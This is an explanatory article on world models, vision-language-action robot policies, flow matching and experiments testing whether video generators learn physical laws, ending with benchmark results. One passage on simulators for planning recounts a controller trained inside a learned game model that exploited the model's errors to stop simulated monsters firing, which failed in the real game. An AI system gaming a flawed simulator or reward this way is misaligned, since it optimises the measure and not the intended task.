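# World models and vision-language-action systems: generating future frames for physical understanding and robot action

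## What it means to generate a future, and why that might help

A world model is an AI model that predicts the next observation from the observations so far and, in many versions, from the action an agent takes. An observation can be a video frame, a robot's sensor readings or a compressed code for either. Some researchers think that being able to generate images or video of what happens next gives a model a grasp of physics and a way to choose actions. Experiments can test whether video generators learn physical laws, whether generated images help a model reason about a physical scene, and whether predicted futures help a robot act.

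### Predicting the next observation

Picture a camera above a kitchen table. A robot's gripper is touching a mug that stands ten centimetres from the edge. A world model assigns probabilities to what the camera will show next:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t,\ a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera frame at time step $t$ and $a_t$ is the robot's command at that step. For a four-centimetre push, the model should assign nearly all the probability to frames in which the mug is a little nearer the edge. For a fifteen-centimetre push, it should predict frames in which the mug tips and then falls.

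The formula includes past frames because it takes at least two frames to tell whether a mug at the edge of the table is at rest or sliding. It gives probabilities because the frames don't show whether the mug is full or how slippery the table is, so several futures fit the same past. It includes actions so that the model can predict what would happen if the robot pushed harder, rather than only what usually happens.

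To look further ahead, a model can treat its own prediction as the newest observation and predict again:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t+H-1}) = \prod_{k=1}^{H} p(o_{t+k} \mid o_{1:t+k-1}, a_{1:t+k-1})$$

When a model generates each frame from the ones before it, small early errors carry into all the later frames. Many video generators avoid this by producing all the frames of a short clip together.

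Whether a system counts as a world model depends on what counts as an action. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, accept anything from a robot command to a camera position or a written instruction, so by that definition a text-to-video generator qualifies, with the prompt as its action. The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses "world model" more narrowly. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes his view that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", along with a complaint that the term is becoming a buzzword.

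World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, classifies world models by what they output. A renderer outputs pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state of the world, meaning every object with its position, speed and other properties, which a camera can't record directly. A planner outputs actions. A renderer could produce a clip of the mug falling without any explicit record of where the mug is in three dimensions.

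The idea comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions. It can then try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise, much as an engineer can design a bridge in thought instead of building several and sending a train over each. Craik added that a model must work like the thing it imitates in the respects being studied, but need not look like it. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea but combined oscillations to track the water level. Video generators are designed to produce output that looks like the world, and the worry is that the process behind it may or may not work like the world.

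Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, brought the idea into modern deep learning, building on systems Schmidhuber described around 1990. For a car-racing game, they trained one network to compress each frame into a code $z$ of 32 numbers. A second network, with a memory $h$, modelled $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, the probability distribution of the next code given the current action, code and memory. A small controller picked the action from $z_t$ and $h_t$. The two larger networks had about 4.8 million parameters and the controller had 867, so almost all of the system's capacity to learn about the game was in the world model. For a second game, they trained the controller entirely inside the world model's predictions, which they called a dream.

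A later survey of the same name, *World Models* (2026), follows this design through the Dreamer agents to Genie, a model that generates interactive environments. Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The article quotes the engineer Dai Qionghai, who gives an example much like the mug. He says people can foresee the path of a cup sliding off a table, judge the danger and step in, and that this ability is the hardest for AI to learn.

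### Models that act and models that draw

A robot needs a policy, a rule for turning observations into commands. One kind of policy, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements without predicting the future. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named this class of model in *RT-2*. They started with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, and trained it to output robot commands as text.

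RT-2 receives the camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. It answers with a string of eight integers. One marks whether the task is over, three give the gripper's movement through space, three give its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. The range of each quantity except the end-of-task marker is divided into 256 equal bins. If a command could move the gripper up to ten centimetres either way, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres. Software converts the integers back into a movement, the arm moves, and the camera supplies the next image. Brohan and colleagues trained on web images and text alongside the robot demonstrations because they found that this made the policies generalise better.

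The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran one to three times a second and produced one command each time. Many later models instead predict an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before the next prediction. To control an arm that takes 50 commands a second, a model that runs twice a second has to output 25 at once. During that half second, the robot does not react to anything new in front of the camera. The commands are also specific to one embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, grippers and cameras.

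A standard VLA predicts actions without generating images of their results. World action models, usually built on a pretrained video generator, learn to predict both future frames and actions.

Another way to join the two is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one observation to a later one. A world model starts from the mug and the push and predicts where the mug ends up. An inverse dynamics model starts from the mug before and after and works out the push. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, it maps the current frame and a series of predicted frames to an action chunk:

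$$a_{t:t+H-1} \sim q(\cdot \mid o_t, \hat{o}_{t+1:t+H})$$

The hat marks frames that a model has generated. Using two models reduces the amount of robot data needed, because the video model can learn from footage without recorded commands, and only the inverse dynamics model needs examples labelled with actions. However, the inverse dynamics model still outputs a movement when the generated frames are physically impossible, such as when the mug jumps across the table without anything touching it and no push could produce the change.

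For questions about a scene, the corresponding system is a unified multimodal model, which both understands and generates text and images. Given a photograph of the mug and a question about what a push will do, it can reply in words, draw the result, or alternate between written steps and generated images (an interleaved chain of thought). *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes how the designs differ. Some models turn images into tokens and predict them one at a time, like words. BAGEL and similar models process text and images in one transformer but generate the images by removing noise. Others pass the output of a vision-language model to a separate image generator.

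Many models called "unified" still use separate image encoders for understanding and generation, because understanding relies more on the meaning of a scene and generation more on its visual detail, according to *What Generation Knows* (2026). Combining both tasks in one model does not guarantee that it can use what it learns from generating images when it answers questions.

### From noise to a frame

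Most current video generators and many robot policies produce their output by denoising, which turns random noise into a clean image, video or action chunk over several steps. Flow matching is a method for training a network to do this. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives its simplest form.

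Take a training clip and write all its pixel values as one long list of numbers, $x_1$. Draw a list of the same length from a normal distribution and call it $x_0$. Pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1 at random, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the clip. In between, it moves along a straight line with constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives only the mixture and the time, and has to estimate that velocity. Training reduces the squared error, averaged over many clips, noise samples and times:

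$$\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

If a pixel has a noise value of −0.6 and a true value of 0.8, the mixture at $t=0.25$ is −0.25 and the correct velocity is 1.4.

To generate a new clip, the program starts with random noise. It then repeatedly gets a velocity from the network and moves the sample a short way in that direction, until $t=1$. With $K$ equal steps, each update adds $v_\theta(x_t,t)/K$. In a world model, the network also receives the past frames and the action, so the finished sample is one draw from the distribution over next observations given those inputs.

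Sampling takes many steps because the paths that samples follow are curved, even though the network is trained on straight lines between noise and data. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that the paths curve because lines from many different pairs of noise and data run through the same region, and a network that minimises squared error learns the average of their directions. The averaging is worst at the start, when the sample is pure noise and gives no information about which clip it should become. A single full-length step from there would land on the mean of all the possible clips. If the mug falls in half the possible futures and stays put in the other half, that mean is a faint mug in both places. Shorter steps let the sample drift towards one future, after which the estimates point to that future more and more clearly.

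Diffusion, the older method behind many image generators, also trains a network to undo added noise. Lipman, Chen and colleagues showed that flow matching covers the usual diffusion paths as special cases and also permits straight ones. Flow matching works whatever the numbers represent. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) uses it to train robot policies, where $x_1$ is a sequence of actions. A chunk of 25 commands with seven numbers each has 175 values, while one small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608. Each denoising step runs the whole network once, and the resulting delay is a nuisance for a film-maker but a serious problem for a robot that must respond within a fraction of a second. Developers reduce the computation by denoising a compressed code instead of raw pixels.

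The loss contains no term for gravity or contact. It penalizes a mug hanging in mid-air only by the squared error, which could easily be larger for a badly drawn tablecloth. If the network learns any physics, it does so because physics improves its predictions.

### The argument for generating futures

The case for this route has four premises, and evidence could count against each.

First, video records physical change that text and still images leave out. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper handling a cloth, an event so dense with information that a concise written account of every contact would be extremely hard to produce. But video does not record weight, friction or how hard the gripper squeezes. The case for learning from video would be much weaker if models trained without it answered physical questions as well as models trained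 with it, or if robots kept failing because they lacked quantities that no frame shows.

Second, predicting video well requires a model to represent the regularities in it. No two clips of a falling mug match pixel for pixel, so a model cannot look up the answer, and one rule about falling covers more cases than any collection of clips. This premise is probably the most doubtful step in the argument, because a network might do well by blending similar clips from its training data. In-distribution tests, whose conditions resemble the training data, would not expose this. Out-of-distribution tests, whose conditions differ from that data in a stated way, are more informative. For example, a model trained only on pushes of five to fifteen centimetres might be given a push of thirty. If the mug in its video still moves about fifteen centimetres, the model has reproduced the nearest case in its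 training data. Generated clips that grew more attractive while objects in them kept vanishing or changing shape would also count against the premise. World Labs warns that renderers aim for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy.

The third premise is that the representation a model learns through prediction also helps it with reasoning and control. Li and colleagues at World Labs argue that a model which understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate a push and plan how a hand picks it up. But the knowledge that produces a convincing picture of a falling mug may exist in a form that the rest of the system cannot use. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) treats it as unresolved when understanding and generation help each other and when they interfere. The cleanest test is to train two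 models of the same size on the same data and teach only one of them to generate. If both then reason and act equally well, that would be evidence against the premise. If the data or model size also differed, the comparison could not isolate the effect of learning to generate.

Fourth, video is far more plentiful than robot data. Collecting the demonstrations behind RT-2 took 13 robots 17 months in an office kitchen, and Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to soon match the billions of images and words used to train vision-language models. But they offered this as a reason to build on images and text. Scarce robot data favours video only if video also supplies something that images and text lack, so this premise depends on the first. Most online video also comes without robot commands, and much of it shows human hands. It would count against the premise if a robot model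 gained nothing from internet video beyond what it had learned from its own recordings, or if the advantage disappeared once developers had collected more demonstrations.

Generating future frames can be useful even if a premise behind it is false. A model that only matches familiar cases, without learning any real physics, may still help a robot whose work stays familiar. One can also accept the premises but object to predicting pixels. Raw frames are full of changes in lighting, texture and background that are irrelevant to the task, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so LeCun and others prefer to predict compressed features of the scene.

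### Three uses for a generated future

A system can use generation as a training signal, an intermediate step before an answer or action, or a simulator for comparing actions.

As a training signal, it adds a term to the loss. A robot model that would otherwise learn only from demonstrated actions now learns from

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{future}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the future frames. To predict where the mug will be, the network has to keep track of the mug, and the part that chooses actions can draw on the same internal representation. After training, the robot may skip the frames altogether and output only actions, which saves the time that generating them would take. The predicted frames need not be good enough to watch. To find out whether they helped, a researcher can train the same model with $\lambda$ set to zero.

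A system can generate the future as an intermediate step while it is running. For robots, this is called test-time future generation. The model might generate frames of the mug standing safely in the middle of the table, and an inverse dynamics model would then supply the movements. A question-answering model might draw the mug after the push before saying whether it falls. People can inspect these pictures, and the model uses its extra computation on the case at hand. However, generating a picture delays the answer, and a wrong picture can spoil an action or answer that would have been right without it. Comparing runs with and without the generated frames shows whether this step helps, but a good result gives little evidence about whether future prediction was useful in training.

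A simulator has to accept actions as input. The robot proposes several pushes, the model predicts the outcome of each, a scoring rule $R$ rates the outcomes, and the robot carries out the best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a^{(k)}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat{o}_{t+1:t+H}) \mid o_{1:t}, a^{(k)}\right]$$

With twenty candidates and ten denoising steps for each clip, one decision takes 200 runs of the network. Developers can also use the same simulator to test or train a policy, which otherwise requires physical robots and people to reset the scene. Mei and colleagues list both among the main uses of video models in robotics.

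A simulator used to choose actions mainly has to rank them correctly. Showing a mug in the wrong colour does no harm, and making it always fall slightly too fast may do none either. Errors that make a bad action look good are much more dangerous, because a search over many actions tends to find those actions. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside their model of a shooting game, early versions learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which did not work in the real game.

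## Do video models learn laws or imitate examples? The bouncing-ball experiments

Inertia is a simple way to test whether predicting video well requires learning the regularities in it. A ball that nothing touches keeps its speed, so a network that has learned the rule $v_{t+1} = v_t$ can continue a clip at any speed, while one that imitates similar training clips should make errors at speeds absent from those clips.

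Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* to test whether video models learn physical laws or imitate examples. They first released the study in 2024, after OpenAI had called scaling up video generators such as its Sora a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

### Balls in a simulated world

The experiments used a two-dimensional simulator with plain coloured shapes, because the textures of real footage make motion hard to measure. In the uniform-motion scene, one ball crosses the frame at constant speed. In the collision scene, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the parabolic scene, a ball starts out moving horizontally and falls under gravity. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's mass can be worked out from its size, and its speed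 from the first three frames of the clip. Those frames therefore contain all the information needed to predict the rest of the motion. Real footage often lacks some of it, and may not show, for example, whether a mug is full.

The simulated world measures 10 by 10 units, and each clip has 32 frames, 0.1 seconds apart. In the training clips, the balls have radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4 units per second. For each scene, Kang and colleagues generated sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. They trained denoising networks of 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters from scratch on these sets. They also tried one with 456 million parameters on uniform motion. A separate pretrained network, which they kept fixed, compressed the frames.

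To measure the result, a program finds each ball in a generated frame by its colour, takes the average position of the coloured pixels as its centre, and subtracts successive positions to get a velocity. The error for a clip is

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\hat{v}^{\,i}_t - v^{\,i}_t\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $\hat{v}$ is the velocity in the generated video and $v$ is the velocity in the simulator. The simulator's own uniform-motion clips score about 0.010 on this measure, so a model can hardly do better. Compressing and restoring those clips raises the error only to 0.0105, which means that compression cannot explain a large failure.

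### What more data and bigger models changed

Within the training ranges, larger models and more data reduced error. On uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with 3 million clips.

The out-of-distribution tests kept the same laws of motion but used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, and balls smaller or larger than any in training. The 310-million-parameter model's error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data did not steadily reduce the error, and the 89.5-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million clips. The largest model did no better. In the collision scene, out-of-distribution errors rose when Kang and colleagues also gave the model the starting state as numbers or as a written description.

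The remaining condition tests new combinations of familiar elements. The team used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and collide. Every scene has a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. The team held back ten combinations for testing. People watched the generated clips and marked those that broke physical laws.

| Model size | Combinations in training | Training clips | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
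|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues plausibly credit the improvement to the variety of combinations rather than the amount of data, but both increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Judging clips by eye is also a looser standard than measuring velocity error, because a clip can look fine and still differ from what the simulator computed. In the clips that people rejected, balls typically vanished, or rigid bars broke on contact and then mended.

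### A ball at a missing speed

To find out what the models do instead of applying a law, the team left middle speeds out of the training data. One training set contained only balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0 units per second.

Suppose such a model is given three frames of a ball moving at 2 units per second, at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 units from the left edge. By inertia, the ball should be at 7.2 in the last frame. If the model continues the motion at 1.25, the nearest speed in its training data, the ball ends at about 5.0 and the velocity error is 0.75. If it continues at 3.75, the ball leaves the frame before the clip ends. The trained models did drift towards the slower or faster speeds they were trained on. When the team narrowed the gap in training speeds, the models got most of the missing speeds right.

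Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the model mimics the closest training example. Taken literally, this is probably too strong. In the collision scene, they left a square region of starting speeds for the two balls out of the training data, and the model predicted well inside this gap even when it was large. It failed only outside the full range of training speeds. A model that copied the single nearest clip would have done badly in the gap too, so blending surrounding examples seems a better description.

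Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a learned law. The team trained one model on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, then showed it slower balls, which it made move too fast. They trained a second model on the same clips plus mirror images, so that half the balls moved the other way. In some of the second model's clips on the study's project page, a slow ball reverses direction just after the frames the model was given. The mirrored clips obey inertia too, so adding them should not have changed the predictions of a model that had learned the rule. Speed alone is also a poor guide to which clips the model treats as similar, since a ball moving right at 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left.

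The team therefore tested which attributes matter most when the model matches examples. For each pair of attributes, they trained on two of the four possible combinations and tested on the other two. For example, after training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned a blue ball into a square. Across 1,400 tests of colour against shape, it kept the colour and changed the shape every time. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, it sped up slow blue balls. The full order of priority was colour, size, velocity and then shape, although size and velocity were nearly level and the model usually preserved both.

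Kang and colleagues suspect that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball alters its whole surface, while squaring it off alters only the corners. They checked this with blue balls and red rings, since filling in a ring changes many more pixels than rounding a square. The model no longer always preserved colour, and sometimes turned a red ring into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring. If the explanation is right, velocity ranks low because the training loss is calculated from pixels, and a ball in slightly the wrong place adds little to it.

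### Do large pretrained generators fail in the same way?

These models were small and trained only on coloured shapes, whereas large generators learn from huge collections of real footage. The scaling results are a weaker guide to large generators than they appear, because all three million clips came from the same range of speeds. Internet video would cover a wider range, and a generator trained on it might appear to follow physical laws simply because its training data had fewer gaps. Good benchmark scores for commercial generators therefore would not settle whether they learn laws or imitate examples.

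Size and training from scratch do not fully explain the failure. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator to train a model with 26 times fewer parameters than the smallest baseline from Kang and colleagues. The model reduces each frame to a set of coordinates and computes their velocity and acceleration from the first three frames. A network then predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic computes the resulting motion. On uniform motion, the model's position error was 0.044 in distribution and 0.046 out of distribution, while the baseline's rose from 0.081 to 0.705. But the design largely builds in inertia, because a ball moving at constant speed keeps that speed if the network outputs zero. The result therefore reflects the choice of architecture more than the discovery of laws from pixels.

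Pretrained video generators do encode some of the relevant physical quantities. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the denoising process of WAN, CogVideoX and LTX backwards from parabolic clips made with the bouncing-ball simulator. Using a linear formula, they recovered the ball's initial velocity from the networks' internal activity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the networks encode how fast the ball is going, but not that they use the right rule to work out where it goes next. Esmati and colleagues caution against treating the results as proof that the models represent physical laws.

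Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested the generated motion itself. They simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamp's swing is a forced response, meaning it depends on both the shaking and the lamp's own dynamics. The team fine-tuned six pretrained video generators, including Wan and Hunyuan, on 5,206 clips of such lamps. They froze the original weights and trained small added modules using only the flow-matching loss, with no physics term. Each model then received a first frame and the ceiling's movement, and generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces.

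Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so pretraining alone had not taught them the skill. After fine-tuning, Wan, the most accurate, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel, on 400 unseen cases.

A low error can hide a missing law, because most of the swings are small and a crude approximation predicts them well. The team therefore tested three features of the motion separately. The lamp should swing most when the shaking matches its natural frequency. It should rise as it moves sideways, because the rod keeps it on a circle. And wide swings should take longer than narrow ones:

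$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the angle of release in radians and $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing. A pendulum one metre long has a period of about 2.01 seconds when released from 10 degrees and 2.15 seconds from 60 degrees. The nonlinear effects behind this difference made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training clips. All six models reproduced the resonance, and five also reproduced both the arc and the longer period, provided they had first seen two seconds of a real swing. To test whether the models were copying the rhythm of those two seconds, the team substituted a false swing whose period did not depend on its width, and most of the lengthening remained.

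The results were much worse when the models were given only one frame of a lamp at rest. Only Wan reproduced the longer period, in three of four runs with different random noise. Hunyuan's lamp stayed frozen at 60 degrees. Since Hunyuan swung the lamp properly when its input showed the lamp moving, an impossible video can come from a wrong estimate of the starting state rather than from not having learned the law. This explanation is weaker for the bouncing-ball models, which always received three frames.

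The most direct evidence against copying comes from tests on lamps of unfamiliar length. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the team tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, then calculated the length implied by each generated swing. For Wan, Hunyuan and a third model, Helios, the implied length always fell outside the training range on the correct side, even when the team gave the model a false length. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while copying the nearest training length would have given an error of 14 to 17%.

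However, those lamps were only slightly outside the range, while the fastest balls in the earlier study moved 50% faster than any in training. The training clips also showed the longer period of wide swings, though rarely. About 1% of the two-second pieces included swings beyond 45 degrees.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models without a pretrained generator, including a small version of Wan. Both had about half the full Wan's error on the familiar kind of clip, and both reproduced the longer period after two seconds of history. But their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for the full Wan. When shown three hanging objects instead of one, both models merged them into a single object in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training clip. Failure in a small model trained from scratch is therefore poor evidence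 about what a large pretrained one can learn. The comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining and size, because the small Wan differed from the full one in both.

Collisions remained difficult even with pretraining. When the team extended the study to a block that rocks and strikes the floor, the model reproduced only 0.31 of the true loss of speed at each impact. Even when given the true preceding frames, it reproduced less than half. The team suggests this may be because impacts are so brief, whereas a pendulum's period affects every swing. This is a serious gap for robots, whose work consists largely of making contact with things.

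### Accurate orbits without gravity

Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test, which is whether the model can use the law for a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of coordinates rather than video. It predicted planets' positions in unseen systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

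Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ a distance $r$ apart. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

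Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to how the transformer received its data in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It never learned this accurately enough to work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. Given a long history of positions, their transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the ellipse and instead developed internal representations of Newtonian force.

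## How well current video generators obey physics when measured

A simulated ball has one exact path, so a program can compute how far the path a model generates deviates from it. Commercial video generators learn from real-world footage, where details such as the friction under a mug or the exact moment a hand let go are unknown. Researchers who test these generators therefore have to decide what counts as correct. They first used films of real experiments as the standard and later used physical laws.

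### Real experiments as the answer key

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 experiments for the Physics-IQ benchmark. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of toppling dominoes interrupts the chain. Others involve liquids, mirrors, magnets and flames. The team ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives a written description and either the first three seconds of a clip or only the last frame of those three seconds, then generates the next five seconds. In the domino clips, the first three seconds end after the first domino has tipped but before it touches the second.

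To compare the generated clip with the real one, a program marks the pixels whose brightness changes between frames. It then computes their overlap, known as intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{Spatial IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Here $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$ are the pixels where anything moves at any time in each clip. If each clip has 1,000 such pixels and they share 500, the score is 500/1,500, or 0.33. A second measure makes this comparison frame by frame, so a ball that follows the right path too late loses points. A third accounts for how often each pixel changes, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth is the mean squared error between pixel values. Two real takes of the same experiment had an average spatial overlap of only 0.68, so the team defined a score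 of 100 as the agreement between real takes.

The best of the eight systems, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. When the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips, it identified Sora's clip as the generated one 55.6% of the time, little better than guessing. It identified Lumiere's 86.9% of the time, although Lumiere scored higher than Sora on physics, at 23.0.

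Eight systems are too few to show that realism and physics are unrelated, and Sora lost points partly because its videos often cut to a new shot, which breaks no physical law. Single clips are better evidence. In one by Runway Gen 3, every frame looks real, but a burning match touches the water in a glass, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

Physically implausible motion can also raise the overlap score. Stable Video Diffusion often added spurious objects and moved things implausibly, but its spatial overlap of 0.132 was close to Sora's 0.138. Movement spread across a frame will cover some of the right pixels by chance.

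### Repairs that changed the ranking

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts in 69 of the 198 test clips and misleading movement in 59. By then, developers had begun to optimise their models for the benchmark, and the highest published score had reached 62.6.

Some prompts were wrong, and others left out details that determined the outcome. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The original prompt gave no indication of the ball's speed, so a video in which the ball stopped before reaching the duck scored badly even though it was a reasonable continuation. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state that the ball hits the duck, leaving the model to generate what happens next. They also added standard instructions for a fixed camera and no extra events. With the old prompt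 for a duck sitting still on a table, the generator Wan 2.2 had added a hand that reached in and touched the duck.

The misleading movement came from things such as the mechanical grabbers that drop objects at the start of an experiment. The grabbers kept moving afterwards, and the benchmark counted this movement as physics to predict. The team froze those parts of the picture, and the whole frame once the experiment was over.

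The scoring formula had a subtler fault. It divided a model's average overlap across all clips by the average overlap between real takes, so experiments that vary a lot from take to take counted for less. Suppose real takes overlap by 0.9 in one experiment and 0.3 in another, and a model reaches 0.45 and 0.3. It has achieved half of what is possible in the first and all of it in the second, an average of 0.75, but the old formula gives 0.75/1.2, or about 0.63. The new formula scores each clip $n$ separately and then averages:

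$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{M}\min\left(1, \frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

Here, $v$ compares the generated clip with the real one, $r$ compares the two real takes, and $M$ ranges over the three overlap measures. Pixel error now makes up a quarter of the score. Previously, it lowered most models' scores by about one point.

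| Model | Original score (rank) | Verified score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 (1) | 32.2 (3) |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 (2) | 34.8 (1) |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 (3) | 33.4 (2) |
| P-Video | 22.5 (4) | 25.3 (6) |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 (5) | 29.1 (4) |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 (6) | 26.5 (5) |

Four of the fifteen pairs of models swapped places. The new formula alone changed no ranks, so the prompts and the cleaned footage account for the difference. Cleaning the footage hurt Wan 2.2 most, which suggests that some of its lead came from matching movement unrelated to the experiments. Better prompts helped every model except Wan 2.2, and Sora 2 gained most because its camera stayed still more often.

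Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts and scoring. This drop is larger than any gap in the table. The model behind a product name can change, so scores published at different times may not be comparable.

### Checking the law without a film

Any test that scores a generated video against a filmed answer penalises other outcomes that physics also allows. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference films. It sets 40 tasks in which a physical law fixes a relationship that a program can measure in the video, such as the ratio of two pendulums' periods. Each of eight generators made four videos per task, 1,280 in total.

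The free-fall task shows how this works. Each generator receives the same starting image, which the team made with an image generator, and a prompt for an experiment in which a ball falls from rest, seen from the side by a fixed camera. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, first rates from 0 to 100 whether the ball persists and the fall is visible. Separately, a program tracks the ball and measures how far it falls in three equal intervals. Under constant acceleration from rest, the distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have the ratio 1:3:5, whatever the strength of gravity or the scale of the picture. The program works out how far the second and third distances are from their correct values, as fractions of those values:

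$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{d_2 - 3d_1}{3d_1}, \qquad \epsilon_3 = \frac{d_3 - 5d_1}{5d_1}$$

The score is $1/(1+e/a)$, where the error $e$ is the root mean square of $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$, and $a$ sets the tolerance. For free fall, $a$ is 0.10.

Suppose a generated ball falls 20, 50 and 70 pixels, when the last two distances should be 60 and 100. The error is 0.24 and the score 0.29. A second measure checks whether the speed rises evenly. Here it rises by 30 and then by 20 pixels per interval, which scores 0.33. The average, out of 100, gives a physics score $P$ of 31. The overall score combines this with the consistency rating $C$:

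$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$$

With perfect consistency, the ball's overall score would be about 42. The eight models averaged only 27, although every free-fall video passed the consistency check. Because the strength of gravity cancels out, a ball that falls in slow motion can still score 100, even though a robot trying to catch it would also need the ball's speed to be right.

If $C$ is below 80, the physics score counts as zero, so the overall result partly reflects whether a model can depict the experiment at all.

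| Model | Consistency | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 98.3 | 51.1 | 57.76 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 91.1 | 49.1 | 54.89 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 90.1 | 35.4 | 42.46 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 69.4 | 37.5 | 37.79 |
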